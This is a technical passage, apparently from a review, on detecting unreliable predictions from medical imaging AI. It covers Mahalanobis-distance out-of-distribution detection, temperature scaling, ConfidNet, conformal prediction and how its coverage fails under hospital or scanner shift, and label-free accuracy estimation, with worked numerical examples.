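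In their survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that measuring uncertainty and detecting inputs unlike the training data are different tasks. Uncertainty can be high for such inputs, but also for familiar ones that are hard to classify.

### Wrong body parts, other hospitals and pacemakers

Distance works best when the image clearly doesn't belong. In *FRODO*, Çallı, Murphy and colleagues (2019) trained a network to detect emphysema on 38,353 frontal chest X-rays. They then mixed 21,176 more frontal chest X-rays with 14,821 unsuitable images, such as side views, heads, arms and legs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.80 for the softmax score. Side views of the chest were the hardest to detect, but the method still rejected 90% of them.

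The suitable images came from a public collection and the unsuitable ones from the researchers' hospital, so some of the separation may be due to the source rather than the body part. Still, a leg looks very different from a chest, and a check for misrouted images is useful in itself.

González and colleagues studied a harder case. Their primary model outlines COVID-19 lung damage on CT scans. They trained it on 160 scans from a public competition and kept another 39 for testing. For scans unlike the training data, they used 70 chest CTs from two other collections, with different scanner settings and patients.

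The model processes each scan in overlapping blocks. For every block, the researchers took the embedding from the middle of the network, shortened it to fewer than 10,000 numbers by averaging neighbouring values, and computed its Mahalanobis distance from the training blocks. They averaged these distances into one score per patient and set the threshold so that 95% of the training scans fell within it.

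The distance missed 4% of the foreign scans and had an AUROC of 0.96, while the softmax score missed 84% and Monte Carlo dropout missed 79%. In one foreign scan, the model marked several healthy regions as diseased, an error that the researchers noted even a trained radiologist might not notice at once. The softmax-based uncertainty for that scan was 0.06, the same as for a scan the model had outlined well. The distance-based uncertainty was 0.61 for the foreign scan and 0.05 for the well-outlined one.

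Smaller changes were harder to detect. When the researchers added blur, noise and other common faults to the 39 familiar test scans, the distance measure missed 45% of the altered scans.

The threshold also flagged too many familiar scans. It should have flagged about 5%, but the published error rates imply that it flagged roughly 13% of the familiar test scans, and about 74% with a second type of network. A likely reason is that the network and the covariance matrix were both fitted to the training scans, so those scans lie closer to the average than new scans from the same source. Setting the threshold on held-out scans would avoid this.

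Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, looked at where in the network to measure distance. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs, using chest X-rays that showed no medical devices, and used X-rays with pacemakers as the foreign images. For this, they labelled half of the frontal images in a large public collection by hand.

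Researchers commonly measure the distance at the last hidden layer. At that layer, the distance had an AUROC of 0.57 for pacemakers, slightly worse than the softmax score's 0.58. At the best layer, its AUROC was 0.75. When the model was trained on men's X-rays and women's X-rays were used as the foreign images, the AUROC was 0.56 at the last hidden layer and 0.72 at the best one. The best layer for women's X-rays differed from the best layer for pacemakers, and artificial grey squares and white rings also had different best layers.

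The other two teams also got their best results from layers further from the output. Çallı and colleagues did best with the third of five layers, and in the lung CT network the last block had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. A plausible explanation is that the last layers keep only the information the task requires.

However, a hospital cannot simply choose the best layer, because Anthony and Kamnitsas found it by testing every layer on X-rays they already knew to be unlike the training data. A hospital that expects pacemakers can run the same test, but the layer that works best for pacemakers may do poorly on other kinds of unfamiliar X-ray.

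### Finding errors instead of foreign images

Hospitals want to know which predictions are wrong, but most of these experiments did not test whether distance identifies them. In the lung CT study, the distance measure flagged many scans that differed from the training data but that the model had outlined well. It also missed scans that resembled the training data but that the model had outlined badly, for example because the damaged areas were very small.

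The same study included 100 scans from the researchers' own hospital, half from patients with COVID-19 and half from patients with other lung diseases. The model did much worse on the other diseases, but the two groups had similar distance scores. The scores evidently reflected that the scans came from a different hospital, but didn't indicate which ones the model would get wrong.

Ramalho and Miranda measured error detection on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On familiar photographs, the softmax score separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.84. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.79 and the average distance to neighbours 0.77. Counting neighbours with a matching label did better than either distance, at 0.82. They explain that most misclassified photographs lie close to the training data, but the model can't tell two classes apart, as with the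 scan at (2, 0). At detecting photographs from unknown classes, the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than the softmax score, with 0.84 against 0.82.

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) give the clearest comparison in medicine, in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*. They trained networks on photographs of skin lesions without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations. They treated 478 images that did contain rulers or annotations as foreign. They scored 16 methods separately on finding the foreign images and on finding wrong diagnoses. The table gives the AUROC of three of these methods for one type of network.

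| Score | Images with rulers | Wrong skin diagnoses | Images with annotations | Wrong breast diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax score | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

The distance was much better at finding rulers and annotations. On skin lesions it was almost as good as the softmax score at finding errors, but on breast images it was little better than guessing. Even the softmax scores were poor. When the researchers discarded the predictions with the largest distances, the remaining ones were sometimes less accurate than the full set.

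Anthony and Kamnitsas edited the rulers and annotations out of the images, ran the networks again, and found that some diagnoses had been right only because of the ruler or annotation. Filtering by softmax score increased the share of these diagnoses among the foreign images that remained. They count as successes in the softmax score's figures, but they would become errors in a hospital where rulers appear with different diagnoses.

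In these experiments, a patient's being unlike the training data is only weak evidence that the model's prediction is wrong. If a chest X-ray model is given an image of a leg, its prediction must be wrong because no answer could be right. But a ruler beside a mole, or a scan from another hospital, may not make an error any more likely.

### The argument that distance answers the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that these methods are unsound even for finding foreign images. A distance score shows whether an input has unusual features, and they give two reasons why this can differ from whether the input came from a different distribution.

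Distance measures can miss unfamiliar images because a network learns only the features that help separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of images correctly. When they showed it dogs, the embeddings almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, because the task had not required the network to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.54. Similarly, a detector trained only to separate bleeds from normal scans may place a tumour among the bleeds.

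Li and colleagues tested how much information an embedding contains by training a simple linear classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and foreign images, an advantage no real monitor has. The classifier still could not cleanly separate the harder foreign collections from the familiar images, and Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features.

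That is too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, and a more flexible one might separate the same embeddings better. The test also used the embedding near the output, and the pacemaker results show that other layers can contain much more of what marks an image as foreign. Still, the dog example shows that the information can be missing from the layer that most people use.

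The other reason is that the best distance depends on the foreign data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is foreign rises with this ratio:

p(x | foreign) / p(x | familiar)

A distance score uses only the distribution of familiar patients. Suppose the embedding is a single number, normally distributed with variance 1 in both groups, with a mean of 0 in familiar patients and 2 in foreign ones. The ratio of the foreign density to the familiar density is then e^(2x − 2). Patients at 2 and −2 are equally far from the familiar average, but the ratio is 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2. A patient at −2 is therefore about 400 times more likely among familiar patients than among foreign ones. If the foreign mean were −2 instead, the two ratios would be swapped.

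Density scores depend on an assumption about the foreign data. They treat the rarest inputs under the training distribution as the most suspicious, which is correct if all foreign inputs are equally likely, because the numerator is then constant. A monitor could assume this when nobody knows what foreign inputs look like, but the meaning of "equally likely" depends on the choice of layer, because inputs spread evenly over one layer's embedding are usually not spread evenly over another's.

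Li and colleagues found the directions in the embedding that best separated one foreign collection of images from the familiar ones, and measured distance only along those directions. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one foreign collection worsened detection of the others.

They also question the goal of flagging images from a different hospital, since users may prefer a model that handles those images well. Designers build networks to ignore harmless changes, so the networks' outputs are a poor way to detect them.

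### How far the proposed repairs go

Several methods still use distance but try to fix these problems. One measures distance at several depths of the network. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) divided a network into four parts, gave each part its own detector and flagged an X-ray if any of the four did. Across two kinds of foreign image, X-rays with pacemakers and X-rays of women, the four detectors reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of foreign and familiar images classified correctly) of 71.4%, against 68.1% for the best weighted sum of layers. Both systems were tuned on the same kinds of foreign image they were tested on, so these figures are upper bounds. Extra detectors also add false flags. If each of four independent detectors wrongly flags 5% of familiar patients, together they wrongly flag 18.5%.

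Another repair is the relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed for foreign images that resemble the familiar ones. It subtracts the squared distance to the average of all the training data:

relative distance = D_c² − D_0²

D_0 uses the mean and covariance of the whole training set, regardless of class. Ren and colleagues found that familiar and foreign images look the same along most directions in an embedding, so these directions only add noise to the sum. Subtracting D_0 largely removes their contribution. This raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81 when the familiar images were photographs in 100 classes and the foreign ones came from ten other classes.

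The subtraction can also remove what makes a scan unusual. In the two-number example, with equal numbers of scans in both classes, the combined training data have a mean of (2, 0) and variances of 5 and 0.25. For the unfamiliar scan at (0, 2), D_0² is 2²/5 + 2²/0.25 = 16.8, so the relative distance is 16 − 16.8 = −0.8, the same as for a scan exactly at the "no bleed" mean. The ambiguous scan at (2, 0) gets 4 − 0 = 4, so the relative distance ranks it as more unusual than the unfamiliar scan.

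This may be why it did worse than the plain distance on rulers and annotations, which have little to do with the diagnosis. The benefit also depends on the network. When Ren and colleagues took a large network already trained on other images and trained it further on their 100 classes, the plain distance reached 0.94 and the relative distance 0.93. Li and colleagues found that the relative distance made little difference or did worse on networks of a similar design. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix instead, and reports gains for both distances on similar-looking foreign photographs. The adjustment still has to work on foreign images that aren't known in advance.

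A more direct way to address the missing-feature problem is to use an embedding from a network trained on something broader than the clinical task. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes self-supervised features, which a network learns from unlabelled images. Such a network is more likely to represent the difference between a dog and a cat, or between a tumour and a bleed. Li and colleagues agree that training on large and varied collections helps. But even with the largest network they tested, trained on internet-scale data, more than 5% error remained that their linear classifier could not remove.

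A score based on a separate network's embedding measures how unusual the patient is in that embedding, and the primary model may still perform well on the patient. But the monitor no longer needs access to the primary model's internals, though it still needs training cases or a good substitute for them.

The remaining option is to combine distance and confidence. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a version for language models that converts each score into a rank and merges the ranks. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis and softmax scores together, which helped some networks recognise photographs of textures as foreign but gave no clear advantage on two other foreign collections. Where the embeddings of foreign and familiar images overlap, the softmax score cannot separate them either, because the network computes it from the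 same embedding.

The results are somewhat better for finding errors. Ramalho and Miranda's second network, which combines neighbours with the softmax score, detected errors on familiar photographs with an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.84 for the softmax score alone. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) first discarded predictions with a large distance, then those with a low softmax score. The remaining predictions were more accurate and fewer of them came from foreign images, but the two filters together discarded more predictions than either would alone. A scan with a tiny bleed can still pass both filters if it closely resembles the normal training scans and the model is confident that there is no bleed.

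## Confidence fitted to labelled cases

Distance to the training data is a weak guide to errors partly because it mostly doesn't reflect how well the primary model did on similar cases. To build other monitors, developers compare the primary model's output with the known answers for a set of cases, then fit a rule that converts the output for a new patient into a better probability, a predicted error or a list of plausible answers.

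### Temperature scaling

Networks tend to become overconfident during training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can reduce its training penalty further only by making its scores more extreme, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Their remedy is temperature scaling. The number that divides the raw values *a* and *b* is the temperature, T:

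softmax score for "bleed" = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T))

A temperature above 1 pulls the scores towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0% and 100%.

Developers choose T on held-out cases, because the network gets almost all its training cases right and its extreme scores look justified there. For each candidate T, they add up −ln(p) across the held-out cases, where p is the score the network gives to the correct answer. This total, the negative log likelihood, penalises confident mistakes heavily. They choose the T with the lowest total.

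Suppose a network is right on 8 of 10 held-out scans, and on every scan its raw output is 3 higher for the predicted class than for the other class.

| T | Score for the predicted class | Negative log likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 6.49 |
| 2.16 | 80% | 5.00 |
| 4 | 68% | 5.37 |

The best temperature brings the score to 80%, the share of right answers. On real scans the gap between the raw values varies, so a single temperature is a compromise.

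Fitting a single temperature, T, to labelled cases often works well. For a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, Guo and colleagues fitted T to 5,000 held-out photographs and reduced the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction with about 10,000 parameters overfitted the held-out photographs and raised the error to 25.5%. These results depend on the held-out and new cases coming from the same distribution, so they don't carry over to a change in prevalence.

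In a two-class model with a threshold of 0.5, temperature scaling changes the stated probabilities but not their order. The model predicts the class with the higher raw value, and its confidence in that prediction is:

1 / (1 + e^(−|a − b| / T))

For any T, the confidence increases with the gap |a − b|. Scans with gaps of 3 and 2 have confidences of 95% and 88% when T is 1, and 82% and 73% when T is 2. A monitor that flags the least confident tenth of predictions therefore flags the same scans before and after scaling. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) points out that such rescaling only moves the cut-off for flagging.

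Many products use a different threshold, in which case scaling can change the predictions. If the threshold is 0.06 and *a* − *b* is −3, the score is 4.7% and the output is "no bleed". With T = 2 the score becomes 18%, so the output changes to "bleed" unless the developers also raise the threshold to about 0.20. With three or more classes, scaling can also change the ranking of cases by confidence, because each confidence also depends on the spread of the other classes' raw values.

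### A second network that predicts errors

A monitor can improve the ranking in a two-class model only if it uses more information than the gap between the two raw values. ConfidNet, which Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, takes this extra information from the primary model's embedding.

If a detector gives a healthy scan a score of 0.9 for "bleed", its confidence in its prediction is 0.9, but the probability it assigns to the correct answer is only 0.1. Corbière and colleagues call this second number the true class probability. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, it is above 0.5 for every right prediction and below 0.5 for every wrong one. With K classes, a value above 1/2 means the prediction is right and a value below 1/K means it is wrong, while a prediction with a value in between may be right or wrong.

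The true class of a new patient is unknown, so ConfidNet must estimate the true class probability. The researchers freeze the primary model and run its training cases through it. A small five-layer network converts each embedding into a number between 0 and 1, and training reduces the squared difference between that number and the true class probability. The researchers then copy the primary model's earlier layers and adjust only the copy to improve the estimate, so the primary model's predictions do not change.

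ConfidNet detected errors better than the softmax score in all six tests, but most of the gains in AUROC were small. On photographs in ten classes, its AUROC was 0.921, compared with 0.915 for the softmax score and 0.885 for TrustScore. The tests used digits, everyday photographs and street scenes, but no medical images.

A method like this learns from the primary model's mistakes, but a large network may make very few on its training cases. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), which trains a confidence estimate in a different way, reports that when this happens, the network starts to give low confidence to cases that should be easy.

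A confidence method can be fitted to held-out cases instead of training cases, but there may be too few of them. Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data and measured how well it picked out errors by average precision, where 100% is perfect. For one network that classified handwritten digits, average precision fell from 57% with the training cases to 33% with the held-out ones. That network was more than 97% accurate on both sets, so the smaller held-out set had fewer mistakes to learn from. On photographs in 100 classes, where accuracy was 96% on the training cases and 66% on the held-out ones, training ConfidNet on the held-out cases worked slightly better.

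Suppose a bleed detector is 99.9% accurate on its 18,370 training scans and 95% accurate on new ones. The training set contains about 18 mistakes, and a held-out set a tenth of its size contains about 92. If missed bleeds make up the same share of errors as in the Veterans Affairs study, only about seven of those 92 are missed bleeds, which leaves very few examples for learning what a missed bleed looks like.

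### Predicting where doctors disagree

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, tried to predict which patients doctors would disagree about. They used photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors had graded from 1 (no diabetic retinopathy) to 5 (the most advanced form). Patients at grade 3 or above need a specialist. Most photographs had between one and three grades, and for more than 20% of them the doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed a specialist.

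The researchers measured disagreement as the chance that two grades, drawn at random from those given to a photograph, differ:

disagreement = 1 − Σ p_g²

Here p_g is the share of doctors who chose grade g. If two doctors choose grade 2 and one chooses grade 3, disagreement is 1 − (2/3)² − (1/3)² = 0.44. Disagreement above 0.3 counted as high.

They compared two approaches on the fifth of patients they had kept out of training. In one, they trained a classifier to predict the spread of grades and calculated disagreement from its output. In the other, they trained a network to predict high disagreement directly. The direct approach had an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.766 for the best classifier.

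A second test used a small set of photographs that three doctors had discussed until they agreed on a grade for each. The task was to predict when the majority of individual grades would differ from this consensus. The direct networks had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.81, and the classifiers 0.78 to 0.79.

Raghu and colleagues also prove that the classifier approach overestimates disagreement when doctors have information that the network lacks. For example, two patients might have identical photographs but different medical histories, so that every doctor gives the first patient grade 2 and the second grade 3. A classifier that has only the photograph assigns each grade a probability of 50%, which implies a disagreement of 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5. The real disagreement is zero for both patients, and a network trained on disagreement can learn this.

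Disagreement between doctors is only a substitute for error by the primary model. Doctors may all agree about a scan that the model misreads because of a metal artefact, and if they all overlook a tiny bleed, there is no disagreement to predict. But a hospital could train a network to predict disagreement without access to the primary model, provided that several doctors had read enough of the hospital's images.

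### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the correct one. It works with any primary model that gives a score to each class. With a bleed detector and a 10% error allowance, the steps are:

1. Collect 99 held-out scans with known answers. These are the calibration set.
2. Give each scan a nonconformity score, which is high when the correct answer fits the model's output badly. A common choice is 1 minus the softmax score of the correct answer. If a scan shows a bleed and the model gave "bleed" 0.82, the nonconformity score is 0.18.
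3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. This is a quantile of the scores. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new scan, work out the nonconformity score that each possible answer would have, and keep every answer with a score of 0.70 or less. The answers that remain form the prediction set.

| Softmax score for "bleed" | Nonconformity of "bleed" | Nonconformity of "no bleed" | Prediction set |
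| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 | bleed |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | bleed, no bleed |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | no bleed |

A set with both answers can serve as a flag. So can an empty set, which the second scan would get if the cut-off were 0.35.

For n calibration cases and an error allowance α, the cut-off is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and an allowance of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. With 8 cases and the same allowance, k would be 9, but there is no ninth score, so the set has to include every answer.

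The guarantee depends on exchangeability, so the order of the new patient and the calibration patients must not matter. The proof is short:

1. Add the nonconformity score of the new patient's correct answer to the 99 calibration scores, and assume that no two of the 100 scores are equal.
2. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that it ranks 90th or lower, counting from the smallest, is therefore 90%.
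3. If it does, at most 89 calibration scores are smaller, so it is no larger than the 90th smallest of them, which is the cut-off.
4. The prediction set contains every answer whose score is at or below the cut-off, so it contains the correct answer with a probability of 90%.

Ties can only raise this probability. The proof holds even if the primary model is poor, but the cut-off is then higher and the sets are larger. The calibration cases must be held out from training. A network usually fits its own training cases better than new patients, so the two groups' scores are not exchangeable.

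### What the guarantee does not cover

The 90% is an average over both patients and possible calibration sets. A hospital has only one calibration set, and with 99 cases its true coverage (the share of patients whose prediction set contains the correct answer) will usually be between about 83% and 95%. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) likewise warns that coverage in a real deployment can fall below the stated level.

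Average coverage can hide poor coverage in a subgroup. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which 95% of a skin clinic's patients are white and 5% are black. Coverage of 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients would still satisfy a 90% guarantee. In the paper's experiment with seven skin conditions, coverage was above the target for common moles and below it for the other six conditions, including melanoma.

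This problem is worse for rare diseases. On the Veterans Affairs scans, a method that always returned the set "no bleed" would easily meet a 90% target while missing every bleed.

Nor is there a guarantee for individual patients, or for the predictions that a monitor leaves unflagged. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two ways to reach 90% coverage with two classes:

| | Correct single answer | Both answers | Wrong single answer |
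| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First method | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Second method | 0% | 90% | 10% |

If a hospital flags every prediction set that contains both answers, eight in nine of the first method's unflagged predictions are right, while all of the second method's are wrong. Real models rarely fail this badly, because confident predictions are usually more accurate. But that pattern comes from the softmax score, and the conformal step does not guarantee it.

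Wide sets can also be unhelpful. A radiologist learns nothing about the diagnosis from "bleed or no bleed". With more classes, the extra answers can mislead. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compares prediction sets with the sets of labels several experts gave the same cells. The prediction sets reliably contained the true class but often added unlikely classes.

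### Testing whether a patient fits the reference cases

Conformal methods can also express the rank of a new score as a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 7 of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 0.08. The prediction set contains every answer whose p-value is above the error allowance. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient with a p-value of 0.37 for survival and 0.08 for death. With an error allowance of 5%, the set contains both outcomes. At 15% it contains only survival, and at 40% it is empty.

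According to Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, an empty prediction set typically means that the patient is very different from the training data. However, a two-class model can easily fail to produce an empty set for such a patient. Its softmax scores add up to 1, so if nonconformity is 1 minus the softmax score, at least one of the two answers always has a nonconformity of 0.5 or less. If a chest X-ray model confidently calls an image of a leg "healthy", that answer has a very low nonconformity.

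A better test for unfamiliar patients uses a nonconformity score that doesn't depend on the answer, such as the distance to the training data. The p-value is roughly the share of held-out patients who are at least as far from that data. A monitor that flags every patient with a p-value of 0.05 or less will, on average, flag no more than 5% of patients who are exchangeable with the held-out ones. Setting the threshold on held-out patients avoids the extra false flags that González and colleagues got when they set it on training scans. COMPOSER, a sepsis model in routine use, uses a similar test to withhold some predictions.

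The guarantee limits false alarms about familiar patients, but the test may still miss unfamiliar ones, and the model may be right about patients the test flags.

### New scanners, hospitals and case mixes

Olsson and colleagues tested conformal prediction on prostate biopsies. They trained a cancer detector on 6,951 biopsies from a Swedish screening trial and calibrated it on another 837, with an error allowance of 0.1%. On 794 new biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, only one prediction set left out the correct answer, whereas the detector alone made 14 mistakes. The method flagged 175 of these biopsies (22%), but the detector was right about at least 161 of them.

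The result is good, but the calibration set was too small to guarantee it. The researchers calibrated each class separately, and an allowance of 0.1% requires at least 999 cases per class. They had 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer.

They also tested the method on 179 biopsies with rare tissue types that pathologists find difficult. The detector alone made 44 mistakes, while the conformal version made 3 and flagged 143 biopsies. None of the prediction sets was empty, so each flagged biopsy had a set containing both answers.

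To isolate the effect of a new scanner, the team scanned the same 449 slides on two scanners and trained a detector on images from only one. The error rate stayed within the allowance on that scanner's images but exceeded every allowance they tried on images from the other. The guarantee also failed on slides from two outside laboratories. A statistical test comparing the new predictions with those on the calibration set could detect the change after 49 slides from the new scanner, and after 10 and 12 slides from the outside laboratories.

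More recent work on eye disease found larger failures. Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, trained networks on 2,930 photographs from an Indian hospital and calibrated them on 366 more. With a 90% target, one network's coverage was 90.5% on new photographs from the same collection and 65.7% on photographs from another Indian clinic. Its coverage was 30.2% for the clinic's photographs of severe disease, which made up 18% of the clinic's collection and 5% of the training photographs. A different network's coverage fell from 92.0% to 63.2% on a third collection.

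A change in prevalence can break the guarantee even if the images stay the same. Mehrtens and colleagues resampled tissue images so that the shares of tumour and healthy tissue changed, and coverage fell below the target. Coverage also fell when they moved the model from three clinics to two others.

In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) reports an even steeper drop. Five models of kidney disease had coverage of 80% to 98% on patients from the Indian hospital that supplied their training data, but 21% to 25% on patients from Boston. This is weak evidence about conformal prediction, though, because there were only 97 Boston patients, and 7 of the 24 inputs were missing and were filled in with typical values from the Indian data. The models' AUROCs in Boston were between 0.48 and 0.58, so their predictions were close to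 guesswork.

Yang and colleagues had a much better result. They predicted deaths from sepsis with a model from one Boston hospital and tested it on 10,362 patients from a database covering 208 US hospitals. With a 10% error allowance, the error rate was 10.5% in Boston and 11.8% elsewhere, while the share of patients flagged for review rose from 29.4% to 38.6%. The main change with less familiar patients was therefore that more of them were flagged. The death rates in the two groups were almost the same (16.5% and 17.0%), which probably helped.

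The 11.8% is a share of all outside patients, including those who were flagged. Among the roughly 6,400 who were not flagged, the prediction was wrong for 1,221, or about 19%. Yang and colleagues compare their method with the same model without conformal prediction, which was wrong for 43.8% of the outside patients. That is a weak baseline, because a rule that predicted survival for everyone would have been wrong for only 17%.

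### Weighting, grouping and local recalibration

*Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review of AI that analyses maps of brain connections, recommends several repairs for differences between scanners and hospitals. One is to weight the calibration cases. Each case counts in proportion to how much more common its inputs are at the new hospital:

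w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Suppose 90 of 99 calibration scans have thick slices and 9 have thin ones, but half of the new hospital's scans have thin slices. Each thin-slice scan then gets a weight of 5.5 and each thick-slice scan a weight of 0.55. The cut-off now depends heavily on the nine thin-slice scans, and by a common rule of thumb the weighted set is about as informative as 33 unweighted cases.

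Weighting needs no correct answers from the new hospital, but it works only under covariate shift, with accurate weights and no new kinds of patient. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tests it on pancreatic cancer. When the researchers moved their model to a different group of patients, coverage was 84.7% with or without weighting, against a target of 95%. A likely reason is that the relation between inputs and answers had changed too, which these weights cannot correct.

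Another fix is to group the calibration cases by class and give each class its own cut-off. The guarantee then applies to bleeds and healthy scans separately, so a method can no longer meet its target by ignoring bleeds. The guarantee also holds if only the prevalence of bleeds changes, because the scans within each class still look the same. Grouping by class doesn't protect against a new scanner, however. Olsson and colleagues used it, and their guarantee still failed when the scanner changed.

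Hospitals can group by sex, age or skin colour in the same way, but each group needs its own calibration cases. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that these cases are hard to collect for rare conditions and might be more useful for improving the classifier.

For diseases with ordered grades, Hasan and colleagues restricted each set to neighbouring grades, such as moderate and severe. At the clinic where the first network had done badly, this raised coverage of severe disease to 71.0%, compared with 43.1% for the best other method, but coverage was still far below the 90% target. The average set grew only slightly, from 1.65 grades to 1.87.

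Recalibrating on labelled cases from the new hospital is the most dependable fix. Mehrtens and colleagues did this with 1,000 images from the two unfamiliar clinics, and coverage returned to its target. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports a similar result on images from an outside collection. After recalibration on 1,000 of them, coverage on another 1,000 was 90.2% for a 90% target and 94.6% for a 95% target. With the 95% target, 6.4% of the prediction sets contained two or more cell types, compared with none on the original data.

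Recalibration restores coverage but doesn't make the primary model more accurate. If the model is barely more accurate than chance at the new hospital, most prediction sets will contain every possible answer.

A hospital can recalibrate without the training data, the weights or the embeddings. It needs a score for each class, which some closed products provide, and correct answers for its own patients. Getting those answers takes the most work. To collect 99 bleeds at a prevalence of 2.7%, staff would have to establish the correct answer for about 3,700 scans, and they might have to do so again after an upgrade to the scanner or the product.

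## Estimating accuracy and detecting drift over many patients

Several other methods use recent patients' inputs or scores, together with data from the model's development, to estimate how often the primary model is right or to detect that its inputs have changed. They don't need correct answers from the new hospital. Their results apply to a whole batch of patients and don't show which predictions are wrong.

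### Accuracy from confidence scores

The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence, but this works only if the model is still calibrated on the new patients. Two other methods correct the estimate using held-out cases. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, has three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on held-out cases.
2. Find the confidence cut-off at which the share of held-out cases above it equals that accuracy.
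3. Count the share of new cases above the same cut-off. This is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose a bleed detector is right on eight of ten held-out scans and then processes ten new ones.

| | Confidence in each prediction | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out scans | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.70, 0.62 | 0.87 |
| New scans | 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.78, 0.72, 0.68, 0.63, 0.57 | 0.80 |

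Eight of the ten held-out scans score above a cut-off of 0.75, which matches the model's 80% accuracy on them. Six of the ten new scans score above it, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 60%. The two held-out scans below the cut-off may not be the two that the model got wrong, because ATC matches only the number of scans below the cut-off to the number of errors.

Difference of confidences (DoC) subtracts the drop in average confidence from the known accuracy:

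estimated accuracy = held-out accuracy − (average held-out confidence − average new confidence)

Here that is 80% − (87% − 80%) = 73%. The same ten scans give an estimate of 80%, 73% or 60%, depending on the method.

Garg and colleagues found that ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and text benchmarks. But ATC assumes that the old cut-off still suits the new data, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method must fail for some kinds of shift.

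ATC can also use distance to the training data. A new prediction then counts as right only if its confidence is above the cut-off and its embedding is within a set distance of the training data, such as the distance within which 99% of held-out cases fall. If one of the six confident scans lies beyond that limit, the estimate falls from 60% to 50%. This helps when the model is confidently wrong about unfamiliar patients. But if a new scanner puts every scan beyond the limit, the estimate is 0%, even if the model still classifies the scans well.

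### Estimating sensitivity and predictive value

Overall accuracy is a poor guide when disease is rare. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) extended ATC and DoC to estimate the full confusion matrix, which counts true and false positives and negatives.

They apply each method separately to positive and negative outputs. For ATC, they set the cut-off for "bleed" outputs so that the share of held-out "bleed" outputs above it equals the held-out positive predictive value. They set the cut-off for "no bleed" outputs the same way, using the negative predictive value, which is the share of "no bleed" outputs that are right.

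Suppose a detector gives 100 "bleed" and 900 "no bleed" outputs in a month, and the method estimates a positive predictive value of 60% and a negative predictive value of 98%. The estimated counts are then:

- True alarms: 100 × 0.60 = 60
- False alarms: 100 − 60 = 40
- Correct "no bleed" outputs: 900 × 0.98 = 882
- Missed bleeds: 900 − 882 = 18

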